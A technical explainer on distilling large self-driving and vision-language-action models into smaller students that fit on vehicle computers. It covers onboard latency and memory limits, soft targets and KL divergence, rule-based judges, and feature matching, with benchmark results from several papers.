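# Teacher-student distillation for putting large driving models on vehicle computers: what is transferred and what is lost

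## Why the largest driving models do not fit in a car

Teacher-student distillation trains a compact neural network, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. Developers of self-driving cars use it because their most capable models are too large for the computer a car can carry. The teacher stays in a data centre, where memory, power and time are limited mainly by budget. The student runs in the vehicle and must produce a new driving plan roughly ten times a second. The robotaxi company Waymo, in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, describes its teachers as too big to run on vehicles. *LLM Info* (2026), a reference page the chipmaker NVIDIA published in August, likewise presents the company's open driving models as teachers that run in the cloud, while smaller students drive the vehicles.

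### What a driving model takes in and puts out

A driving model takes in camera images, the car's recent motion and some indication of the route, and sometimes also radar or laser measurements. It outputs a trajectory, the car's planned path over the next few seconds, as a list of timed points called waypoints.

NVIDIA's largest open driving model has 34 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets and that the computer must multiply with every input. The model card, *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026), lists six cameras with four recent frames each, a text prompt and the motion history as inputs. The model outputs 64 waypoints, a tenth of a second apart, reaching 6.4 seconds ahead. At 100 km/h, the waypoints are 2.8 m apart and the last is 178 m down the road. A separate controller turns this path into steering and braking, and a new path normally replaces it long before the car reaches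 the end.

Many driving models map sensor data to a trajectory in one step. They contain no language model, which keeps them small and fast, but they do not explain why the car braked. A vision-language-action model produces text as well as a trajectory. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines the term by its parts. A language model with an image encoder in front is a vision-language model, and adding a component that generates steering and acceleration makes it a vision-language-action model.

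Their dissection of Alpamayo 1, a 10-billion-parameter predecessor of Alpamayo 2 Super, shows the order of events:

1. The software cuts each camera image into small patches and turns them into tokens, the units that a language model processes. Words and word-pieces are tokens too.
2. The language model processes all the input tokens in parallel. Engineers call this step prefill.
3. The model writes a reasoning trace, a short text on the causes of the driving decision (slowing down because a pedestrian is crossing, say). It writes one token at a time, and each token depends on all those before it.
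4. The action component starts from 64 random pairs of acceleration and curvature and refines them in ten rounds, drawing on the model's stored internal state from the earlier steps. Simple vehicle geometry then converts the result into waypoints.

The third step turns out to be the expensive one.

### Measuring how well a model drives

An open-loop test compares a driving model's predicted trajectories with recorded ones, and the predictions do not affect the scene. In a closed-loop test, the model drives a simulated or real car, so its actions change what it sees next.

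The usual open-loop measure is the average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between predicted and recorded waypoints. If three predicted waypoints miss the recorded ones by 0, 1 and 2 m, the ADE is 1 m. Because traffic often allows several sensible futures, developers commonly let the model predict several trajectories and count only the best:

$$\text{minADE}_K=\min_{k=1,\dots,K}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert p^{(k)}_t-g_t\rVert$$

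Here $p^{(k)}_t$ is waypoint $t$ of the $k$-th prediction, $g_t$ is the recorded position at that moment, and $T$ is the number of waypoints. Suppose the recorded driver waited behind a parked lorry. In five of six predictions, the car swings out around the lorry, and these miss the recording by 3 m on average. In the sixth, the car waits, and the average error is 0.4 m. The minADE₆ is therefore 0.4 m, a good score, even though the car might well have carried out one of the other five predictions.

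The trajectory a model rates most likely can be much less accurate than the best of several it generates. In NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the paper behind Alpamayo 1, a version with half a billion parameters had a minADE₆ (the average error of the closest of six trajectories) of 0.8 to 1.0 m over six seconds, depending on whether it was given the route. On clips from the same dataset, the trajectory the model rated most likely was off by 2.12 m.

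A deeper weakness of open-loop tests is that they hide errors that build up, because they put the car back at its recorded position before every prediction. If a model drifts 2 cm towards the kerb with each decision and makes ten decisions a second, the car is a metre off line after five seconds in a closed-loop test, but in an open-loop test the error never grows. Other traffic doesn't react to the model either. In its technical introduction to Alpamayo 2 Super, NVIDIA explains that if the model changes lanes, a replayed neighbouring vehicle keeps to its recorded path. This also happens in some closed-loop tests. In the *Alpamayo-R1* simulations, the tested car moved freely, but the other vehicles and pedestrians still followed their recordings.

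A common closed-loop measure is the driving score, used in the Bench2Drive benchmark, which runs in the CARLA simulator. It multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor for each infraction. CARLA's standard factors are 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting another vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that completes 80% of its route and hits one vehicle scores 80 × 0.6 = 48. The score does not distinguish a car that finishes the route after hitting a pedestrian from one that drives flawlessly and stops halfway, since both score 50. NVIDIA's simulator, AlpaSim, instead measures the average number of kilometres between events such as leaving the road or coming too close to someone.

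In *Alpamayo-R1*, increasing the model from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters cut minADE₆ by 11%. The improvement looks smaller above that size. On 1,434 difficult samples, NVIDIA measured a minADE₆ of 0.911 m for the 34-billion-parameter model and 0.916 m for the 10-billion-parameter Alpamayo 1.5, a difference of half a centimetre. The larger model also had a better closed-loop score, 1.50 ± 0.13 against 1.37 ± 0.10, but the ranges overlap. Its lead was clearer on LingoQA, a test of questions about driving scenes, where it scored 79.2 against 74.2. The larger model also had more training data, so size does not explain all of these differences. Still, the averages suggest that the extra parameters improve scene understanding more than they improve the match to a recorded path, and a student could lose much of that understanding with little change in its minADE.

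### The arithmetic of a vehicle computer

At 100 km/h, a car travels about 42 m if it takes 1.5 s to respond to camera input, and about 4 m if it takes 0.15 s. *Alpamayo-R1* gives 100 ms as the typical limit for real-time driving. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, a study of robot models by Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026), likewise treats ten decisions a second as acceptable.

This section uses two NVIDIA computers as reference points, DRIVE AGX Orin and its successor, DRIVE AGX Thor. NVIDIA's *DRIVE AGX Developer Kits* lists the memory and speed of both.

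Whether a chip keeps up depends on two of its rates. Jiang and colleagues use a standard approximation, the roofline model, for the time $T$ that an operation takes:

$$T=\max\left(\frac{\text{arithmetic operations}}{\text{operations per second}},\ \frac{\text{bytes read and written}}{\text{memory bandwidth}}\right)$$

When a model generates text, the slower of the two processes, which limits its speed, is nearly always reading from memory. A chip can store only a little data next to its arithmetic units, so it keeps the parameters in main memory and has to read them again for every token (word-piece). At one byte per parameter, a 34-billion-parameter model requires reading about 34 GB per token. On Thor, that takes 34 GB ÷ 273 GB/s = 0.125 s. The arithmetic, about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, would take less than a ten-thousandth of a second at the chip's peak rate,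 so the arithmetic units would be idle almost all the time.

The table carries this through for a 40-token reasoning trace, the length that *Alpamayo-R1* used for its timings.

| | DRIVE AGX Orin | DRIVE AGX Thor |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 32 GB | 64 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 200 GB/s | 273 GB/s |
| Peak 8-bit operations per second | 254 trillion | 1,000 trillion |
| Power of the developer kit | 200 W | 350 W |
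| 34 billion parameters, 40 tokens | 6.8 s (does not fit in memory) | 5.0 s |
| 2.5 billion parameters, 40 tokens | 0.50 s | 0.37 s |

A car at 100 km/h travels 138 m in five seconds and 10 m in 0.37 s. These times are lower bounds for generating text in the ordinary way, because they leave out image processing and trajectory generation and assume that the memory runs at its full rated speed. When Jiang and colleagues compared their formula with a carefully tuned robot model on a desktop graphics card, the real system reached 73 to 83% of the predicted speed. However, the five-second figure is slightly too high because Alpamayo 2 Super uses only 32 billion of its 34 billion parameters for text, which reduces the time to 4.7 seconds.

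Measurements support the estimate. In *Characterizing VLA Models*, Vishwanathan, Subramanian and Raghunathan (2026) ran a 7-billion-parameter robot model on the robotics versions of Orin and Thor. Thor had five times the computing power, but the model ran only 1.4 times faster on it, close to the ratio of the two memory bandwidths. Jeon and colleagues timed Alpamayo 1 on a DGX Spark, a desktop computer with the same rated memory bandwidth as Thor, 273 GB/s. The model generated 10 tokens a second, while the formula gives a maximum of about 17 for its 8-billion-parameter language model at two bytes per parameter. A single trajectory took about 4 s. Better software cut the time for six trajectories requested at once from 13.3 to 4.1 s, which is still forty times the limit.

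*Alpamayo-R1* reports a much shorter total time, 99 ms, but on an RTX 6000 Pro Blackwell, a workstation card that reads memory at roughly 1.8 TB/s, more than six times as fast as Thor. Generating 40 tokens took 70 of the 99 ms, and a variant that produced only a trajectory took 29 ms. At 1.75 ms per token, the card can have read at most about 3 GB for each token, so the timed model was either far smaller than 8 billion parameters or heavily compressed.

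Switching off the reasoning trace would not be enough to get the teacher into the car, because generating text is only one of the obstacles. *VLA-HWBench* (2026), a benchmark of vision-language-action models on small computers, found that different resources limited different steps after optimisation. Memory bandwidth limited the steps that handle few tokens, software limited image encoding and prefill, and the CPU limited data preparation. If each of 24 camera frames became 160 tokens, as with the default encoder in *Alpamayo-R1*, prefill alone for a 34-billion-parameter model would take Thor a quarter of a second at its peak 8-bit rate.

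As published, Alpamayo 2 Super needs more memory than Thor has. NVIDIA measured a peak of 72,115 MiB, or about 76 GB, with two bytes per parameter and seven cameras, while Thor has 64 GB for everything that runs on it. At one byte per parameter, the weights would fit on Thor but not on Orin. Power is also a limit. NVIDIA (2025) rates the Thor developer kit at 350 W, and NVIDIA's *DRIVE AGX Orin Development Platform* (2025) lists the older Orin kit at 200 W; both figures are for the whole kit. For the automotive version of Orin, Ditty (2022) gave 50 to 60 W with air cooling and 100 W with liquid cooling. The H100, the data-centre processor on which NVIDIA tested Alpamayo 2 Super, can draw 700 W by itself.

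A better chip is unlikely to solve the problem either. The peak computing rate roughly quadrupled from Orin to Thor, but memory bandwidth rose by only 37%. Vishwanathan and colleagues simulated vehicle-class chips with much faster memory, and models of 10 to 100 billion parameters still made fewer than ten decisions a second. Even a data-centre B100, which Jiang and colleagues list at 8 TB/s, would need 0.17 s to read 34 GB forty times. Running the model in a data centre would also add the delay of a mobile connection, and the car would have no plan when the connection dropped.

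A developer could instead run a large, slow model alongside a small, fast one. Jeon and colleagues point out that high latency is acceptable in such a pairing. This is surely true for some decisions, such as whether to turn round at a blocked road, which can wait a few seconds. But if a child steps out from between parked cars, the car has to react before the large model can produce an output, so it relies on the small model alone. Anything the large model has learned about such situations therefore has to be transferred to the small one beforehand.

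Because the largest driving models do not fit in a car, there is a case for training a smaller student model. NVIDIA's vehicle-sized model, Alpamayo 2 Edge, has a 2-billion-parameter language model and a separate action component. *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026), from NVIDIA, reports that the model takes 160 to 190 ms on Thor to turn a camera image into a trajectory. A car at 100 km/h travels about 5 m in that time. The model writes a reasoning trace only when the situation calls for one, which limits the delay because generating 40 tokens at one byte per parameter would alone take an estimated 0.29 s.

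### Distillation and the other ways to shrink a model

Distillation is older than self-driving language models. In *Model Compression* (2006), Buciluă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil trained small networks to reproduce the answers of large collections of models. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean gave the method its present name and form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They argued that the probabilities a trained network gives to wrong answers carry information. A network that sees a handwritten 2 may give a small probability to 3 and a far smaller one to 4, which indicates that the image looks more like a 3 than a 4. An ordinary label of "2" doesn't include this information, so they trained the student on soft targets, which are the teacher's probabilities for all possible answers.

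"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports a test on handwritten digits in which a large network misread 67 of 10,000 images. A smaller network misread 146 when trained on the labels alone, and 74 when also trained to match the large network's soft targets, the probabilities it assigned to each digit.

A second experiment is closer to the worry about rare situations. The three researchers removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student then misread 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, but only 14 after they corrected a single number, a bias that made it too unlikely to answer "3". It had learned most of what a 3 looks like from the teacher's probabilities on other digits. The result is encouraging, but digits are much simpler than traffic, and the researchers chose the correction by looking at the test set. A driving developer has no such list of the cases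 that the student has never seen.

A small model can be trained without a teacher, on recorded driving alone, but each recording contains only the path the driver took. At an amber light, it might show that the driver stopped. A teacher can assign a 60% probability to stopping and 40% to carrying on, so the student learns that the case was close. The teacher can also label unannotated footage and simulated scenes in which nobody drove. However, the student also learns the teacher's mistakes, which is one reason developers often train on both recorded driving and the teacher's outputs.

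Quantisation stores and computes a model's numbers with fewer bits, which keeps the network intact and makes each parameter faster to read. Reading time falls in proportion to the number of bits, but not by enough. At four bits per parameter, the 34-billion-parameter model still needs 2.5 s for 40 tokens on Thor. At one bit, the lower limit of ordinary quantisation, it would need 0.6 s.

Pruning removes individual connections or whole layers from a trained network. To get from 34 billion to 2.5 billion parameters, a developer would have to remove 93% of the model. Networks rarely work well after that much pruning unless they are retrained, and the original model is an obvious choice of teacher for the retraining.

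These methods combine well, and developers use them together. NVIDIA describes the model that runs in the vehicle as both distilled and quantised. Distillation is the step that allows the student to be a different and much smaller network, with whatever structure suits the chip. *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*, Hugging Face's announcement of Alpamayo 2 Super, describes two ways an offline teacher can supervise such a network, through the teacher's outputs and through its intermediate features.

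## Copying the teacher's outputs: trajectories, probabilities and scores

In output distillation, the student learns only from the answers the teacher produces. The developer needs no access to the teacher's internal workings.

The developer runs the teacher on a large collection of driving clips, stores its output for each clip, and trains the student to give the same output from the car's own sensors. The teacher can be slow because it runs offline. At five seconds per clip, a hundred processors label a million clips in 14 hours. The outputs also need little storage. A path of 64 waypoints takes about half a kilobyte, so a million paths fit in half a gigabyte.

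The developer can keep as little of the teacher's output as one trajectory per clip. In robotics, *TAD* (2026) uses a fixed bank of teacher trajectories, without probabilities or further queries to the teacher, and compares this approach with one in which the teacher rates actions throughout training. A teacher can also supply a probability for each of several manoeuvres, or a score for each of several thousand candidate paths.

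### Soft targets and temperature

A network that chooses among options first computes a raw score $z_i$ for each one. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i(T)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature evens out the probabilities but keeps their order. Suppose the car comes up behind a cyclist, and the teacher's scores for three manoeuvres are 4, 2 and 0:

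| Manoeuvre | Score | Probability at $T=1$ | Probability at $T=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 4 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| Overtake with a wide gap | 2 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| Squeeze past within the lane | 0 | 0.02 | 0.19 |

The columns add up to slightly more than 1 because of rounding.

Hinton and colleagues used the same high temperature for teacher and student during training and set it back to 1 afterwards. With $p$ for the teacher's probabilities, $q$ for the student's and $y$ for the manoeuvre in the recording, the loss that training reduces is

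$$\mathcal{L}=-T^2\sum_i p_i(T)\log q_i(T)\;-\;\lambda\log q_y(1)$$

The first term rewards agreement with the teacher, and the second rewards agreement with the recording. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with a much lower weight on the recording, so $\lambda$ is small. The factor $T^2$ keeps the balance between the terms roughly constant when the developer changes the temperature.

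A student might score the three manoeuvres 4, 0 and 2, which puts the last two in the wrong order. If the recorded driver stayed behind the cyclist, this mistake can't be detected from the recording, because the student already gives the right manoeuvre a probability of 0.87. It can be detected from the small probabilities in the soft targets. During training, the first term changes each score in proportion to $T(p_i-q_i)$. For the wide overtake, this is 0.10 at temperature 1 and 0.48 at temperature 4, so the higher temperature makes the correction almost five times as strong.

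The small probabilities the teacher gives to other manoeuvres also differ between clips with the same recorded manoeuvre. In a clip where the car follows a bicycle, a good teacher gives a wide overtake almost no probability if a lorry is approaching in the opposite lane. The student can then learn from this clip that the lorry matters, even though the car only followed the bicycle.

Hinton and colleagues showed that distillation at a very high temperature amounts to matching the teacher's raw scores. These include the scores for absurd options, which may be mostly noise because the teacher's training hardly constrains them. In their digit experiment, students with at least 300 units per layer did about equally well at any temperature above 8, but students with only 30 units per layer did best at temperatures between 2.5 and 4. A student much smaller than its teacher may therefore do better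 if it ignores the least likely options, though some of those may be the ones that matter in an emergency.

### When the average of two good answers is a bad one

A trajectory is a list of coordinates, so the simplest student predicts the coordinates directly, and training reduces their squared distance from the teacher's. This is regression, and it works well if there is only one good trajectory.

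Suppose the teacher passes an obstacle 2 m to the left half of the time and 2 m to the right the other half, and nothing in the images indicates which. If the student predicts a sideways position $x$, its expected squared error is

$$\tfrac12(x-2)^2+\tfrac12(x+2)^2=x^2+4$$

The squared error is smallest at $x=0$, so the student drives into the obstacle. Using the absolute distance instead doesn't solve the problem, because the expected error is 2 m at every position between the two paths, including the middle. If the teacher goes left 60% of the time, minimizing squared error moves the student only 0.4 m to the left, and it still hits an obstacle of ordinary width.

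The same happens with timing. If the teacher either stops 5 m before the stop line at a junction or continues to 45 m past it, the average path ends 20 m past the line, quite possibly in crossing traffic.

A common remedy is to let the student propose several trajectories and correct only the one closest to the target. The others can then represent different manoeuvres, but with only one target per scene, nothing trains them to do so. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Drive-JEPA* that the proposals of such a planner collapsed into a single manoeuvre.

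### Covering every option or settling on one

If the student outputs probabilities, the developer needs a measure of how far they are from the teacher's. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which has two directions:

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}\qquad\qquad D(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

The left-hand formula is forward KL and the right-hand one is reverse KL, where $p$ is the teacher's distribution and $q$ is the student's. Forward KL differs from the soft-target term above only by a constant, so minimising one also minimises the other. Both divergences are zero when the student matches the teacher exactly, so the choice between them matters only if the student is too small or too simple to match it.

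Suppose the teacher gives 49.5% each to passing left and right, and 1% to driving straight on into the obstacle. The table compares two imperfect students:

| | Left | Straight on | Right | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |
| Student that spreads its probability | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Student that settles on one side | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |

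Forward KL favours the student that covers both of the teacher's options, even though that student gives a third of its probability to a crash. The student favoured by reverse KL commits to passing on the left, which is sensible here, but it has lost the option of passing on the right and is far more confident than the teacher.

Forward and reverse KL differ most for rare options. If a student drops a 1% option entirely but keeps the others in the same proportions as the teacher, its reverse KL is only 0.01, while its forward KL is infinite. Reverse KL therefore barely penalises a student for losing a rare option such as an emergency swerve. However, if the student can output only a single bell curve over sideways positions, forward KL again averages the teacher's options and centres the curve on the obstacle.

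The driving methods below that copy probabilities all use forward KL, which needs only stored teacher outputs. For whole trajectories, reverse KL generally requires the teacher to rate the student's own outputs, which is a form of on-policy training.

### Waymo's ensemble of forecasting models

Waymo's *Scaling Motion Forecasting Models with Ensemble Distillation* (Ettinger, Goel and colleagues, 2024) is an early driving example that keeps many options. To predict where other road users will go, a task called motion forecasting, the researchers trained 20 copies of one model from different random starting points and used all 20 together as the teacher.

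Each copy predicted 64 trajectories with probabilities. The researchers could not average the trajectories one by one across copies, because the fifth trajectory from one copy might be a left turn and the fifth from another a U-turn, so they pooled the predictions and clustered them into a smaller set that kept the variety. The student then learned to give these trajectories a high probability, at a temperature of 8, and also trained on the recorded paths.

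The table gives the results on Waymo's public test set. Mean average precision (mAP) is higher when a model gives high confidence to predictions that come true.

| | Computation per prediction | mAP (higher is better) | minADE₆ (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1 | 0.412 | 0.545 m |
| Student | 1.36 | 0.438 | 0.546 m |
| Ensemble of 20 | 20 | 0.446 | 0.549 m |

The student kept about three quarters of the ensemble's gain in mAP with a fifteenth of the computation. Its slightly larger size probably does not explain the gain, since a conventionally trained version with 1.96 times the computation reached an mAP of only 0.419. The minADE₆ hardly changed, so on this test the student mainly got better at judging which futures were likely.

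Students did better when they learned from more trajectories. In a validation experiment with 28 teachers, mAP was 0.43 with 64 merged trajectories and 0.37 with six. But the student in these tests was about as large as one member of the ensemble, so the result is only weak evidence about compressing one very large network into a small one.

### Copying probabilities over planned paths

*DistillDrive* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, ICCV 2025) applies the idea to the car's own path. Its privileged teacher receives the annotated positions of road users and lanes, while the student works from sensor data. The teacher assigns probabilities to a set of typical manoeuvres, and a forward KL loss pulls the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Other losses match the student's internal features to the teacher's.

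On nuScenes, an open-loop benchmark, the average collision rate was 0.13% for the comparable planner SparseDrive, 0.06% for the student and 0.05% for the teacher. The validation set has only about 6,000 frames, so the student's improvement over SparseDrive amounts to a handful of frames. In a separate comparison of the distillation losses, the probability loss alone lowered the collision rate only from 0.132% to 0.129%, so copying the probabilities did not produce the improvement. The two feature losses, each used alone, lowered the rate to 0.084% and 0.092%. Yu and colleagues explain that their planner relies mainly on the part that predicts coordinates, which the probability loss hardly affects.

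They also tested the student on NAVSIM, a benchmark that simulates a four-second plan while the other traffic follows its recording. The score is

$$100\times\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

NC stands for no at-fault collision, DAC for staying on the drivable area, EP for progress, TTC for keeping a safe time to collision, and C for comfort. Each lies between 0 and 1. A safe and comfortable plan with 80% of the possible progress scores 92, while a plan that leaves the drivable area scores 0.

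The student's total score was 86.2 and the teacher's was 86.5, but they made different mistakes. The student scored higher on avoiding collisions (98.1 against 97.5) and lower on staying in the drivable area (94.6 against 96.0). Nearly equal total scores therefore do not show that a student behaves like its teacher.

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoDriveVLA*, distinguish single-trajectory distillation, in which the student copies one path, from multi-trajectory distillation, in which the teacher produces several. Their method combines the two. The teacher is a vision-language-action model with 3 billion parameters, the same size as the student, but it also receives camera images from the next few seconds. It drafts a trajectory, refines it, and generates variations by randomly switching off parts of its internal state. Generating several candidates helps to find a more accurate target,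 but the student learns only from the one closest to the recorded path, through forward KL at a temperature of 5 and a feature loss.

The full method, which also includes a loss on visual features, raised the NAVSIM score of the 3-billion-parameter model from 81.9 to 85.3. An 8-billion-parameter model of the same family scored 83.3 without distillation. The gain on nuScenes was much smaller, with the average position error falling from 0.55 to 0.52 m, compared with 0.20 m for the teacher. Most of the teacher's advantage came from information about the future, so a student given only information about the present cannot reproduce it.

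### Rule-based judges as teachers

A teacher can be a rule-based program instead of a neural network. The teachers in the Hydra-MDP line of work include programs that check a path for collisions, comfort and other criteria. In *Hydra-MDP*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) grouped 700,000 recorded trajectories into as many as 8,192 typical ones. For every training scene, they simulated each typical trajectory with the true positions of all road users and stored a separate score for each criterion.

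The student receives only sensor data and learns to predict all these scores, as well as how close each candidate is to the human driver's path. In the car, it combines its predictions and picks the candidate with the best total. Even bad candidates are useful in training, because they teach the student that a particular path would end in a collision in that scene, information that a human recording never contains.

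The NAVSIM scores show how much each step contributed:

| Training and selection | NAVSIM score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of human drivers only | 80.9 |
| Imitation plus the judges' total score | 80.2 |
| Imitation plus a separate score for each criterion | 83.0 |
| The same, with tuned weights when choosing a path | 85.7 |
| The same, plus a score for progress | 86.5 |

Training the student on only the total score made it slightly worse, which Li and colleagues attribute to the score's irregular distribution. A total of zero also doesn't show whether the car hit someone or left the road. The largest single gain, 2.7 points, came from reweighting the predictions when choosing a trajectory, with far less weight on human likeness than on the rules.

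These results need some caution because the judges that train the student use the same criteria as the benchmark that tests it. A high score shows that the student has learned those criteria, but it isn't trained on anything they leave out. In *Hydra-MDP++*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) found that their planner had faults the criteria missed. It broke traffic rules, strayed from the lane centre and swung between left and right in successive plans. They extended the score to cover these faults and added matching judges. The extended score rose from 79.5 to 80.6, while progress fell from 80.4 to 79.2.

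With a larger image encoder, *Hydra-MDP++* scored 91.0 on the original NAVSIM measure, compared with 89.1 for a rule-based planner that was given the true positions of everything around it. That planner had a known braking flaw, so the comparison makes the student look better than it is. The larger version took 271 ms per plan on a V100, an older data-centre processor, which exceeds the 100 ms limit.

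### Several good paths, and the problem of choosing

A fixed list of candidate trajectories limits the car to those on the list. Newer methods score trajectories to find several good ones for each scene, then train the student to generate its own trajectories near them.

In *Drive-JEPA*, Wang and colleagues added the best-scoring candidates from such a list to the human path as extra targets. A measure of the diversity of the student's proposals rose from 24% to 40%. But the car could now switch between more paths from one plan to the next. A measure of comfort across successive plans fell from 69.7 to 47.9, and the overall extended score dropped from 86.1 to 84.5. Adding a selection rule that favours paths close to the previous plan raised the overall score to 87.8. With this rule, one extra target per scene was enough, as the score was 87.2 with none, 87.8 with one and 87.5 with eight.

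*FPD-Drive* (2026) takes its targets from a teacher with access to the recorded future. It keeps up to four safe trajectories per scene, at least 1 m apart on average, and assigns each to a different student proposal. No proposal has to match two targets at once, so the student doesn't learn to average them.

In *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026) use no teacher network. They bend and stretch the recorded path, simulate the results, and keep about 27 good alternatives per scene. In 55% of these scenes, at least one alternative scores higher than the human driver. A higher score does not necessarily mean better driving, because humans who scored below 95 almost always lost points for making too little progress, and a driver can lose those points by slowing down for a reason the criteria don't cover.

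Generating a good path is now easier than recognising one. The planner of Rao and colleagues proposes 64 trajectories per scene. The best of them scores 99.8 on average, but the one the planner chooses scores only 94.8. The car cannot compute these scores while driving, because that requires the true positions and future movements of other road users, so it relies on the student's predictions. Scores are hardest to predict when a small difference between paths decides whether the car hits something. Of two paths 20 cm apart, for example, one may clip a parked car and score zero. *FPD-Drive* therefore adds a loss that pairs each highly rated unsafe path with a similar safe one and trains the student to score the safe one higher.

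The strongest version of the planner by Rao and colleagues scored 95.6 on NAVSIM but averaged 46.7 on HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator whose score combines route completion with driving quality. That average was the best in their comparison, but the planner scored only 27.3 on the most extreme scenarios. The two scales are not directly comparable, but errors can build up on HUGSIM, as in any closed-loop test. The step that refines the proposed trajectories improved the average score but made the driving worse in the extreme scenarios.

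## Copying the teacher's internal representations

A trajectory contains little of the information that the teacher used to produce it. If the teacher slows down for a cyclist in one clip and for a flooded lane in another, the waypoints may be almost identical. A student that copies only the waypoints has to find the two causes in the images by itself. Each layer of the teacher's neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers, called features, which differ much more between the two scenes because some of them depend on the cyclist or the water. In feature distillation, the developer trains the student to reproduce some of these features, usually in addition to the trajectory.

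Features give the student more to learn from than waypoints do, but they take up far more space. A path of 64 waypoints consists of 128 numbers. A model that turns each of 24 camera frames into 160 tokens, with 4,096 numbers per token, produces almost 16 million numbers in every layer. At two bytes per number, one layer's features for a million clips would fill 31 TB, while the paths would fit in half a gigabyte. Running the teacher alongside the student during training avoids the storage but slows down every training step. The developer also needs the teacher's weights, so a commercial model that only returns answers over the internet can't be used as the teacher for this method.

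Matching the teacher's internal features can be worth the extra work. Yu and colleagues found that training the student to match these features reduced collisions far more than training it to copy the teacher's probabilities.

### Making two networks comparable

A developer cannot simply subtract the student's features from the teacher's, because the networks usually differ in depth, in the number of tokens and in the length of the list for each token. The usual procedure has four steps:

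1. Choose the layers to match. Common choices are the output of the image encoder and the last features before the trajectory.
2. Project the student's features to the teacher's size. If the student uses 768 numbers per token and the teacher 4,096, a learned matrix converts one into the other. The matrix trains together with the student, and the car normally doesn't need it afterwards.
3. Align the sequence lengths. If the teacher has 256 image tokens and the student 64, the developer can average the teacher's tokens in groups of four.
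4. Penalise the remaining difference, either squared or absolute.

The projection lets the student keep the teacher's information in a more compact form, but it cannot restore information that does not fit in 768 numbers. Averaging can also lose detail. A distant pedestrian may occupy a single token, and averaging that token with three tokens of empty road reduces its contribution to a quarter. The penalty also weights all numbers equally, so a feature that decides whether the car brakes counts no more than one that encodes the colour of the sky.

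### RT-VLA: matching at several depths

*RT-VLA* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) trains a student to match its teacher at three points between the camera and the trajectory. The teacher is the vision-language-action model from *SimLingo* (2025). The student has a smaller image encoder and receives one front camera image, the car's speed, and GPS points along the route. Learned vectors called queries collect information from the image as they pass through the student's network. The last part of the network converts them into two kinds of waypoints, one for the shape of the path and one for the speed along it.

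Let $V$ be the image features, $Q$ the query features, $\hat p$ the path waypoints and $\hat w$ the speed waypoints. The superscripts $S$ and $T$ stand for student and teacher, a bar means that averaging has reduced the teacher's sequence to the student's length, and $\phi$ is a learned projection. The three distillation losses are

$$L_{\text{vision}}=\frac{1}{N D}\left\lVert \phi_v(V^S)-\bar V^T\right\rVert_2^2\qquad\qquad L_{\text{query}}=\frac{1}{M D}\left\lVert \phi_q(Q^S)-\bar Q^T\right\rVert_2^2$$

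$$L_{\text{waypoint}}=\frac{1}{H_p d_p}\left\lVert \hat p^S-\bar p^T\right\rVert_1+\frac{1}{H_w d_w}\left\lVert \hat w^S-\bar w^T\right\rVert_1$$

Here $N$ and $M$ are the student's numbers of image tokens and queries, and $D$ is the length of the teacher's feature lists. $H$ is the number of waypoints of each kind and $d$ the number of coordinates in each. The fractions turn sums into averages, so a long sequence doesn't dominate a short one. Training minimises a weighted sum that also includes $L_{\text{gt}}$, the squared distance from the recorded waypoints:

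$$L_{\text{driving}}=\lambda_g L_{\text{gt}}+\lambda_v L_{\text{vision}}+\lambda_q L_{\text{query}}+\lambda_w L_{\text{waypoint}}$$

The table gives the results on Bench2Drive, with times on an A100, a data-centre processor.

| | Driving score | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|
| SimLingo (teacher) | 85.07 | 1,544 ms |
| SimLingo-BASE (no language) | 85.94 | 41 ms |
| RT-VLA, driving only | 85.19 | 34 ms |

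RT-VLA matches the score of its teacher, SimLingo, and runs 45 times faster. Distillation explains little of this speed-up, most of which comes from producing no text while driving. SimLingo-BASE, the vision-only model that SimLingo extends, takes only 41 ms and has the best score of the three. Unlike SimLingo-BASE, RT-VLA has a separate language branch for explaining logged scenes after a drive.

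The student's lead of 0.12 points over SimLingo is too small to mean anything. One collision with a vehicle on an otherwise perfect route lowers the average over Bench2Drive's 220 routes by 0.18. *SimLingo* also points out that high scores are easier to reach because the routes are only about 150 m long. A car that hits another vehicle once every 1.5 km scores 60 on a single 1.5 km route, but it averages 96 over ten 150 m routes because it scores 100 on nine of them and 60 on the other.

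The teacher's slowness also seems to have little effect on its benchmark score. SimLingo scores within a point of SimLingo-BASE, even though SimLingo takes 37 times as long per frame. In one scene, however, the student had begun to pull out of a parking space after 1.5 s, while the teacher took 27.5 s to get equally far. Huang and colleagues attribute the delay to the teacher's long computing time.

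The student still makes serious mistakes. Huang and colleagues show it missing a fork in the route, running a red light and hitting the car in front. They warn that it may also have inherited systematic errors from SimLingo.

The same student's driving score fell to 34.05 when it was trained without the teacher. This is by far the largest effect of distillation in any of the driving tests discussed here.

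### Orion-Lite: replacing only the language model

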